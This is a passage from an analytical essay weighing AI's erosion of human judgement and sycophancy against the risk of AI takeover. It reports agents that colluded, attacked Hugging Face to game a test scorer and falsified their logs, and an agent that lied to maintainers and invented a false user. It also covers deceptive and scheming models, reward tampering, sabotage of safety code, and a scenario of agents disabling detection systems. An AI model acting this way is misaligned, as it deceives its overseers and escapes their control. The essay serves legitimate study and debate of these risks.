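Researchers who hold both worries see protecting people's judgement as partly a way of dealing with superintelligence. Yang and colleagues say that humanity's ability to handle AI and other risks may depend on how resilient its institutions are to a loss of judgement. How much this matters depends on timing. If AI could escape control within three years, while people's judgement declines over thirty, most of the decline would come too late to affect the outcome. But it matters a great deal now if judgement is already declining among the officials and engineers who have to make the decisions.

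### Eisikovits and the Elon essays

Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, made a simpler version of the case in his 2023 essay *AI Is an Existential Threat*, which Scientific American reprinted. He argued that AI is an existential danger "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense", meaning that humanity would survive but be diminished. The more people let algorithms decide whom to hire, who should get a loan and what to watch, he wrote, the less they practise making such judgements and the worse they become at it. He also feared that recommendation systems would leave less room for chance discoveries, and that ChatGPT would end the writing assignments that teach students to think.

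The losses that Eisikovits describes are not existential in the usual sense, because they need not be permanent. A society that had become bad at judging loan applications could presumably relearn the skill. He also dismissed takeover scenarios as science fiction, because AI at the time carried out specific tasks and was far from able to plan the intermediate steps towards a goal. The incidents that Bengio discusses have made that argument out of date. They do not affect Eisikovits's worry about judgement, which never depended on AI being weak, and more capable AI may well tempt people to hand over more decisions.

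Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* (2026) collects many similar fears. Roger Spitz, founder of the Disruptive Futures Institute, thinks the danger may lie in "superstupidity", a dangerous reliance on systems that people do not understand. Rosalie Day, co-founder of a clinical research software company, expects most people to meet AI with "a despondent shrug", and gives an example that is older than chatbots. For about two decades, employers have used software that ranks job applicants by the words in their applications. She writes that it favoured people with conventional careers who resembled the hiring managers, and that nobody asked how it worked because that would have meant second-guessing progress.

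Janna Anderson, a co-author of the Imagining the Digital Future Center's report (2026), summarises the experts' central worry as a cumulative loss of human agency, until people find it harder to "question, contest or even notice what has changed". She contrasts this with a single catastrophic event. The survey behind the report was not designed to rank the two risks, and the Center did not ask anyone to compare dependence with a takeover. Its essay question was about how people might cope as AI comes to shape their "decisions, work and daily lives", and what would make them resilient, so many answers about dependence were to be expected. The Center describes the exercise as a "non-scientific canvassing". It invited more than 4,000 experts, but only 386 answered any part of the survey, and 251 of those responded to the essay question.

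The respondents also disagreed with one another. Srinivasan Ramani, a member of the Internet Hall of Fame, called AI "the surest way to a global catastrophe humanity has so far invented", while others were hopeful. The essays are more useful as a source of cases such as Day's than as a count of expert opinion.

### The distraction argument

Eisikovits also complained that far-fetched fears of catastrophe obscure AI's subtler harms. Many critics agree. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords said that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in 2024 that the focus on existential threats draws attention away from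 "things that are really important right now". In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) made the same complaint about two 2025 publications that forecast disaster from superintelligence within a decade.

If these critics are right, the case for everyday reliance becomes stronger, because work on superintelligence would be making the present problem worse. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument so that they could test it:

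1. Talk of existential risk from AI has these effects:
   - a. It increases hype and investment in AI.
   - b. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation.
   - c. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - d. Political leaders focus their legislation on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms that AI causes today.

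Talk of existential risk therefore distracts from those harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each of the four effects is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, did rise almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since its success probably both attracted the money and made more people worry about where AI was heading. In any case, more investment could pay for work on both present and future risks.

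AI executives are prominent in policy debates, and their calls for self-regulation could well draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of extinction gave them this influence, since executives in many industries have long had it. Tobacco and energy companies, for example, used their influence to play down risks. Many academics and campaigners with no stake in AI companies also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI.

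The evidence that companies steer discussion towards the future is limited. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, Google took the feature offline and its chief executive called the results "unacceptable". That July, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff warning regulators about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI preferred to discourage discussion of all kinds of harm. These are only two cases, and a company can apologise for an embarrassing product while telling legislators something else in private.

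In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples are evidence that politicians had not forgotten about present harms, although they are final decisions and don't show how politicians had divided their time.

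The second premise assumes that attention to one risk must come at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues reply that fear of a very large risk may lead people to examine many smaller ones, and that rules for present systems may also make future ones safer. They accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, a developer worried about bias might focus on cleaning the training data, which might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

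They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. That is reasonable for the four effects, but a lack of evidence that talk of extinction causes distraction is weaker than evidence that it doesn't. One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development. Their reconstruction of the argument also omits competition for AI safety's money and researchers, which is the kind of distraction that matters most for the field's priorities.

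### What Hoes and Gilardi tested

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi examine whether warnings about existential risk draw public attention away from the harms AI causes now. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

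The researchers divided the participants at random into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

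The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Scale | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
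| | 1–5 | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

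If the headlines had distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen, but only one did. In the second experiment, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points out of 10 lower after reading about existential ones, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, the existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm. The headlines did not cause a large or consistent drop in concern, though a small effect on perceived impact remains possible.

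Hoes and Gilardi also report that people are much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. Participants considered immediate harms more likely, but they rated the impact of the two kinds about equally. The difference is therefore in how likely people think the harms are, and someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely may still want the government to prevent it.

The participants read five headlines once, whereas the distraction argument concerns years of news coverage. They could also rate every risk as serious, because a high rating for one did not limit their ratings of the others. The immediate harms the article describes include bias, misinformation, deepfakes and job losses, but not flattering chatbots. According to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, Hoes herself concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the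 expense of attention to present ones.

### Money, legislators' time and careers

The public can become more concerned about one risk without becoming less concerned about another, but foundations, parliaments and researchers have limited money and time. Hoes and Gilardi did not measure how any of these groups divide their resources.

The limited evidence on funding comes mostly from the period just after talk of extinction became common. Swoboda and colleagues cite data showing that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive money, and that Google searches for the subject held steady or rose. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million to work on AI's present harms. Funding for this work therefore did not collapse, but it might have grown more without the talk of extinction, since interest in AI in general was growing quickly.

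The evidence on politics is mainly the judgement of people who follow it closely. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who once made the distraction argument, has publicly said he was wrong, and the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* (2025). Narayanan distinguishes the idea that individuals are distracted, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from the idea that the coalitions lobbying over policy are. He thinks events have supported neither idea. He also thinks that since Biden's 2023 executive order, campaigners for AI safety and for AI ethics have often benefited from each other, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

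The clearest example on the other side is the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, which emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think this was natural for an international meeting, just as a climate summit concentrates on global warming and leaves local air pollution to others. But officials preparing for the summit could not spend the same weeks on other work.

Mowshowitz suspects that concern about present harms distracts from existential risk. He says arguments over AI ethics have made the word "safety" unwelcome to the US administration, which makes it harder to get a hearing for existential risk. He offers this as an observation about Washington and gives no data. One of his readers pointed out that Hoes and Gilardi's result cannot settle the question, because they reported how headlines about existential risk affected concern about present harms, not the reverse.

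Campaigners also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for the idea that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, a campaign against superintelligence might do well to start with chatbots, and work on the two causes would be complementary, at least in public campaigning.

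Competition between the two problems is harder to avoid within AI safety. A researcher who spends a year measuring flattery cannot spend that year testing whether a model would resist being switched off. Mowshowitz accepts that anyone with limited resources has to choose, although he thinks most measures against one kind of harm are neutral or helpful for the other.

How people define AI safety can partly determine which risks they put first. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) compares two definitions. Under the first, AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, and people prioritise projects by how much they contribute to that. Under the second, it means preventing catastrophic harm from future systems. Research on present or lesser harms then automatically gets lower priority, and experts on those harms lose their place in political discussions of AI safety, however good their work is. Some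 researchers within the field are trying to widen the definition. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes the loss of users' skills as an "underappreciated instance" of misalignment, on the grounds that developers reward immediate helpfulness while users need to keep their long-term abilities.

A narrow definition of AI safety would do the most damage if funders and employers used it to decide whom to support. Grant records, job advertisements and conference papers could show whether they do, and whether researchers moved from studying present harms to studying superintelligence as concern about extinction grew. People in this dispute usually cite surveys and search trends, which cannot show either of these things.

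## The case for putting loss of control first

A person could accept that chatbots weaken people's judgement and still think AI safety should concentrate on superintelligence. The argument for doing so is older than ChatGPT and has five premises:

1. Developers may soon build AI far more capable than people.
2. They do not know how to give it the goals they intend.
3. Many goals would make it useful for such a system to gain resources and avoid correction.
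4. A system that worked against human control could succeed.
5. People could not undo the result.

If all five hold, humanity could permanently lose control of its future, and any work to prevent that has to be done beforehand. Swoboda and colleagues trace the argument through Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and a later paper by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on AI that seeks power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) give the bleakest version in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They write that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

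### From capable AI to a takeover

MIRI's researchers see no reason for AI progress to stop at the human level. Their examples include Go, where within a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can play against itself and learn from every result. Nobody can practise running a company that way, which makes Go weak evidence about how soon AI will surpass people at everything. People who expect superintelligence soon rely more on I. J. Good's idea that AI will speed up its own improvement.

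Achieving a goal exactly as stated can be harmful, as King Midas found when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Training may not even give a model the goal its developers asked for, because it rewards the model's answers without determining what produces them. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made this point at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Field (2026) in *‘Sock puppets’*, he said that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

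The lecturer was Paul Christiano, who helped invent human feedback training at OpenAI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He and Hinton regard that technique as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary of their interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving, but that means relying on systems whose goals are in doubt.

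A wrong goal would matter less if the system let people correct it. Bostrom's imaginary paper-clip AI had a reason to stop people turning it off. His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that acquiring resources, becoming more capable and keeping the goal itself unchanged are also useful for almost any goal. Suppose a hospital tells an AI to cut waiting times. A bigger budget would help. If the managers changed its goal to cutting costs, waiting times might rise again, so a system that judged the change by its existing goal would count it as a loss.

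The thesis describes what would be useful to a system, but a particular system might not pursue it. An AI with a small task and a deadline would have little use for more power, and developers might be able to train systems to accept correction. Melanie Mitchell, who also made the distraction argument, said in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Hinton disagrees, and told the Toronto audience that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things.

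In Christiano's definition of a takeover, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Hinton compares human supervision of superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, and says nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

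Biology also offers a counterexample to the idea that the more intelligent species always wins. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) points out that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period probably helped cause a mass extinction of species, many of them more intelligent than plants. But the example gives little reassurance that humans could control a more intelligent AI, because the plants did not control the animals they helped to kill.

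The clearest difference between a takeover and the harms of chatbots is that a takeover would be irreversible. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but after a takeover, by definition, nobody could withdraw anything. Christiano thinks many people would be reasonably likely to die, and that even if they survived, a takeover would more or less end "human sovereignty and self-determination". Swoboda and colleagues note that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly.

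How much priority this risk deserves depends partly on how one weighs a small chance of an enormous loss, and partly on how small the chance is. Because the argument needs all five premises, modest doubts about each can add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the previous ones are, should give all five together a 33% chance. At 95% each, the combined chance is 77%, and at 50% each it is 3%. These numbers are illustrative, but they help explain how people who have read the same evidence can reach very different conclusions. They also cover only one route to disaster. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish it from accidents and from misuse, such as a small group using AI to make a deadly pathogen, neither of which would require an AI with harmful goals.

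### What happened in 2026

Evidence for some of the premises has become much stronger this year. In the autumn, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month, which helped change Christiano's view of the danger. Such results show that AI can outdo leading experts at some of the hardest intellectual work. They are weaker evidence about its ability at tasks such as negotiation or running an organisation, where no proof checker can verify success.

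A break-in during an OpenAI test in July provided evidence about the goals of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could exploit weaknesses in software, and some of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

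Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Instead of giving up, they looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them. They had already found a way to work out the right answers, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents took part even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it went beyond their task. Agents also tried to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

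The investigators had unusually good access but more material than they could read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR says it noted in the report any removal that was important to its conclusions.

Christiano told the Toronto audience about another case, from a test of Anthropic's Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Field, a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site to complete a challenge. When the software's human maintainers got in its way, the agent lied to them and invented a second user to vouch for it.

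Both cases support the premise that developers cannot reliably give AI the goals they intend. They also give some support to instrumental convergence, since the agents gathered information, recruited help and hid evidence in order to reach a goal. But that goal was a passing test score, and METR's account gives no sign that the agents were seeking lasting power. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended. Nobody has yet seen an AI system that people could not stop, so the premise that such a system could succeed still rests on argument.

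People dispute how close the break-in came to that. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gives her personal opinion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She writes that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the sequence she fears, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and disable the systems that might detect it. They then draw in newer models as the company hands over more of its work, until governments and armies depend on AI that the hidden group controls. She expects that agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months, by about the end of February 2027.

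Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor find the same incident more reassuring. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they point out that the behaviour was discovered while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and "incompetent at hiding their traces". To them, this suggests that dangerous abilities will develop gradually and visibly, leaving time to react.

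Cotra has a good reply to part of this. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, so their failure to hide from people is poor evidence of how well they could have hidden. She fears that later groups of agents will conceal their actions better and that this may have been the last clear warning. Her "50%" is hard to assess, though, because nobody has a scale for the distance to a takeover, and most of the steps she describes have not happened.

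### Is superintelligence really near?

By September these warnings had reached a wide audience. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, attributes this to the Hugging Face incident and to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who said AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". But Sinha thinks such language misdirects public concern.

The computer scientist Cal Newport responded to similar warnings from Anthropic employees that month in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026). He argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, or even whether it is possible. He says that making language models larger will not be enough and that many key innovations are still missing. The companies answer that their models will discover the rest themselves, which he sees as a way to discuss science-fiction scenarios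 without engaging with the technical details.

Nobody can point to a design for superintelligence, but that is less reassuring than it was a few years ago because AI can now find things that people did not know how to find, as the mathematical proofs show. One of Newport's readers objected that in early 2026 the best models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult test of reasoning without language, but had solved it by September. Neither the proofs nor the test scores settle whether AI can make the discoveries that AI research needs.

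El Louadi made a more detailed case in a paper dated 30 November 2025. He argued that sixty years after Good's essay nobody had observed any of the three things the argument requires: sustained self-improvement, "autonomous strategic awareness" or lethal misalignment that developers could not fix. A year later, his claims have fared differently:

- **Self-improvement.** El Louadi wrote that people had originated every major advance in the design of AI models from 2023 to 2025. AI has since taken on more of the research, but people still direct it, so nobody has yet observed the self-sustaining loop that Good imagined.
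- **Strategic behaviour.** Events have largely overtaken this claim. Hundreds of agents divided up work over several days, studied how OpenAI would judge them and falsified records, without anyone telling them to. Whether they were "aware" of anything makes little difference to the risk.
- **Lethal misalignment.** Nobody has observed this, but by the time anyone did, it might be too late to act. Its absence so far is therefore only weak evidence that it will not happen.

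El Louadi also argued that progress was slowing. Spending on AI research rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But no model can score above 100%, so gains shrink as scores approach that limit. The results of 2026 are also hard to reconcile with a general slowdown.

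Chatbot sycophancy, he wrote, shows "excessive deference to human cues", which is the opposite of the cold pursuit of power that the argument predicts. This fairly describes how current chatbots treat their users, and it would be reassuring if the deference were deeply ingrained. But a system could also please people because that earns a high score, and experiments on reward-seeking suggest that some models do learn to favour whoever grades them.

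### Can people keep control without solving the problem of goals?

Some sceptics accept that AI will become very capable but trust human precautions. Newport blames the Hugging Face attack on negligence. He compares OpenAI's experiment to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway, hoping one would avoid a crash long enough to win a contest. If companies continue this way, he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", and he thinks they could avoid even that by following ordinary research safety rules.

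Swoboda and colleagues examine a general version of this idea, which they call the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI could threaten humanity only through human failings such as recklessness, so reducing those failings would be enough and there is little need to study takeovers. They reply that researchers may have to study takeovers to learn which failings matter most, and that people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough. The July incident illustrates the second point. If a leading company neglects basic precautions under competitive pressure, it is unsafe to assume that it will take much harder ones later, and people could lose control through such negligence.

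Kapoor and Narayanan have the most developed alternative, which they introduced in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species with a will of its own. They count electricity as normal too, so the term does not imply that AI is unimportant. In their September 2026 update, they argue that extra money would do more good in AI control (security measures that limit what an agent can do) than in alignment (work on the agent's goals). They say known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and they are cautiously optimistic that, with enough investment, control can keep pace with more capable agents. They also want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do.

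On this view, developers can tolerate some uncertainty about a system's goals if they limit what it can reach, much as a bank limits what any one employee can do with its money. That challenges the premise that a misaligned system could succeed, and it gives companies something practical to do now. But Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise during AI development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. Each admission makes control look harder to achieve in practice.

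Narayanan also attaches a condition to the framework. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), his July keynote lecture, he said that it is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through AI that improves itself. He does not expect one soon. In an online note about a chart of automation at Anthropic, he argues that companies can hand over many tasks to AI without speeding up progress, let alone starting an intelligence explosion. He says many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, and the benefits to users remain unclear. Anthropic's chart still showed 0% at the highest level of automation.

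He does think a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI without people, could upset the balance of control, and he suggests regulating it. His disagreement with Christiano is therefore narrower than the labels "normal technology" and "takeover" suggest. Both think self-improving AI could be dangerous, but they disagree about how soon it is likely to arrive.

### The checkpoints argument

Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that people would have many opportunities to stop a rogue superintelligence. They compared AI's dependence on people for electricity, chips and data centres to people's dependence on plants for oxygen, and said it would give a superintelligence good reason to preserve humanity. People would become dispensable only if machines could run the whole economy, from mining to chip factories. Robotics was advancing much more slowly than software, so they expected building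 such an economy to take a long time, with each major step serving as a "natural checkpoint" for human intervention. An AI could use weapons of mass destruction only if it had access to them, and people could refuse to build weapons that AI controls.

The psychologist Steven Pinker put it more briefly in 2019, writing that the way to deal with a malevolent and tamper-proof doomsday computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then a senior figure at Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice such a danger and turn the computers off.

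Swoboda and colleagues distinguish checkpoints before superintelligence from those after it, and think the later ones offer little protection because a system that far exceeds people at planning and persuasion could find ways around them. It could earn money on financial markets and pay people to do physical work, or use fake voices and videos to impersonate someone in authority. Richards and colleagues anticipated the worry about manipulation and recommended educating people and building tools to detect it, as companies already do against email scams. This would help against ordinary scams, but it is a weak defence against a system that is, by assumption, more persuasive than any human.

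The reply also has a weakness. If "superintelligence" means a system that can get around any obstacle, no evidence about electricity supplies or robots could count against a takeover. Yet even a very clever system would need time to persuade people, and it could not make chips in a factory that hasn't been built. Physical limits might at least slow a takeover and make it easier to notice. How much they would slow it is an empirical question.

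The checkpoints before superintelligence are more promising, and people who fear a takeover rely on them too. The 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development was an attempt to use one. MIRI's researchers likewise think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. But a checkpoint helps only if people are able and willing to stop there, and Christiano worries that they may not be able to. He told Patel that the leading laboratories' security is too weak to prevent theft, so if a company paused for safety reasons, someone else might steal its models or methods and carry on.

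He therefore wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, until they have fixed their security, which he thinks could take six to twelve months. He admits that few people share this view. He also thinks, Constantin reports, that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. So the opportunity that Richards and colleagues described exists, at least for now, but a few companies would have to take it.

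### Current forecasts

Forecasts of a takeover vary widely and often concern different events. The table lists some recent ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, and the researcher Ege Erdil gave theirs in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Chance | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | April 2024 | AI becomes an existential threat (no time limit given) | More than 50% | Bensinger and colleagues |
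| Hinton | Quoted in 2025 | AI wipes out humanity within 20 years | 10% | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Takeover within one year | About 10% | Patel |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Takeover within three years if development continues at full speed | "Something like a coin flip" | Wells |
| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence within one year without a slowdown | About 1 in 3 | Patel |
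| Erdil | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | About 20% | Patel |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Intelligence explosion before 2029 | More than 50% | Patel |

The figures are less precise than they look. Christiano said the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which indicates only its rough size. Assuming that a takeover requires superintelligence, his one-year figures imply that if superintelligence arrived within the year, he would put the chance of a takeover that year at 30% or more. Hinton's two numbers are far apart partly because only one has a time limit.

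Other people give dates or opinions but no probabilities. Patel says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he expects superintelligence by 2030, while Naam is sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). Mitchell called the idea that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative" in 2024, before this year's incidents.

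These are all individual judgements, and people who worry about a takeover may be more inclined to estimate its probability. Nobody can check the forecasts against a record of past takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues note that Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, disagree so sharply that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

The disagreement about timing can matter less in practice than it first appears. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil gives even odds that full automation will take until 2040 or later. But in discussing their forecasts, they agreed that probabilities of 20% and 50% were not very different, and that either was high enough for society to need a serious plan.

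## The view that both risks come from the same training failure

Some researchers think plans for superintelligence should include work on flattering chatbots, because they see flattery as a mild case of a general fault in training. Developers reward whatever a grader scores highly. The grader may be a person, a preference model or a program that runs tests, and its scores reflect only part of what people need. A chatbot can therefore raise its score by flattering users, and a more capable system might do so by falsifying its results or taking control of the scoring.

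### Saints, Sycophants and Schemers

The best-known version of this idea comes from Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*. She asks the reader to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child cannot check references and has to rely on interviews and work trials they design themselves. Some candidates are Saints, who want the child to do well in the long run. Others are Sycophants, who do whatever makes the child happy now or satisfies the letter of the instructions. Others are Schemers, who have their own plans and want the job for the power it brings. All three types can pass, because an adult can easily work out what an eight-year-old hopes to hear.

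Developers are in the child's position when they train a model more capable than themselves and judge it mainly by its outward behaviour. A Sycophant in this sense seeks approval, but need not flatter anyone to get it. Cotra imagines a financial adviser that earns approval by making its customers money and learns to put their money into Ponzi schemes, whose returns look excellent until the scheme collapses. A system that earns approval for developing vaccines quickly might secretly release pathogens it already understands, so that it can develop the vaccines faster.

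Her Schemer takes longer to develop. Suppose developers train a model to design drugs, and early on a better grasp of physics and chemistry nearly always leads to better drugs. Training might then produce a model that pursues scientific understanding for its own sake. Later the model learns enough to recognise that it is in training and that its developers would remove this drive if they saw it. It therefore acts as a Saint would until the developers can no longer correct it.

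When developers catch a Sycophant misbehaving, they can give that behaviour a low score. Cotra worries that this might produce a Saint or only a Sycophant that hides its misbehaviour better, and that developers may be unable to tell which they have.

### How the types come apart

A woman who wants to put her savings into a café asks a chatbot to assess her plan. The chatbot might be honest, try to please her, try to please its grader, or use approval to hide some other aim. If the plan is good, all four kinds of chatbot give the same answer. The table shows what happens when the plan is bad.

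| Chatbot | Good plan: she hopes for a yes and the grader rewards one | Bad plan: she hopes for a yes but the grader rewards candour | Bad plan, and nobody is grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Encourages her | Points out the problems | Points out the problems |
| Pleases its user | Encourages her | Encourages her | Encourages her |
| Pleases its grader | Encourages her | Points out the problems | Hard to predict |
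| Uses approval as cover | Encourages her | Points out the problems | Does whatever serves its own aim |

OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, so users were in effect among the graders, and pleasing the users meant pleasing the graders. If a company then changes its grader to reward candour, the change can expose a chatbot that tries to please the user instead. But three of the four chatbots now give the woman the same sensible warning, so an evaluation for flattery would pass all three, even though only one of them would give the warning for her sake.

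### From flattery to tampering

In the 2024 paper *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model that learns to flatter goes on to worse behavior. They trained the model on a series of tasks that it could exploit for a higher score. The early tasks rewarded it for flattery and for agreeing with a user's politics. In later tasks, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. Finally, the researchers gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward, which it had not had during training.

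The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those it also changed the tests that would have revealed the edit. A comparison model without this training never tampered in 100,000 trials. When the researchers trained the model not to be sycophantic in the early tasks, it tampered less often but did not stop.

Correcting the mild behaviour also reduced the serious one, which is evidence for a link between them. But it only reduced it, which is evidence against relying on that correction alone. The researchers also designed the escalating series of tasks and rewarded the model at every step. The 45 cases of tampering came after the whole series, including the checklists, so they do not establish that flattery by itself leads to tampering.

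Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of Anthropic's real training tasks where those cheats worked. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to do harmful things that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to be aligned. When it worked on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

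Human feedback training on ordinary conversations then made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but most of the wider misalignment did not appear. That misalignment seems to have come less from the cheating itself than from the model learning to do something it treated as forbidden. This complicates the idea that any gap between what training rewards and what developers intend leads towards disaster, because a flattering chatbot may never have had a sign that flattery was unwelcome.

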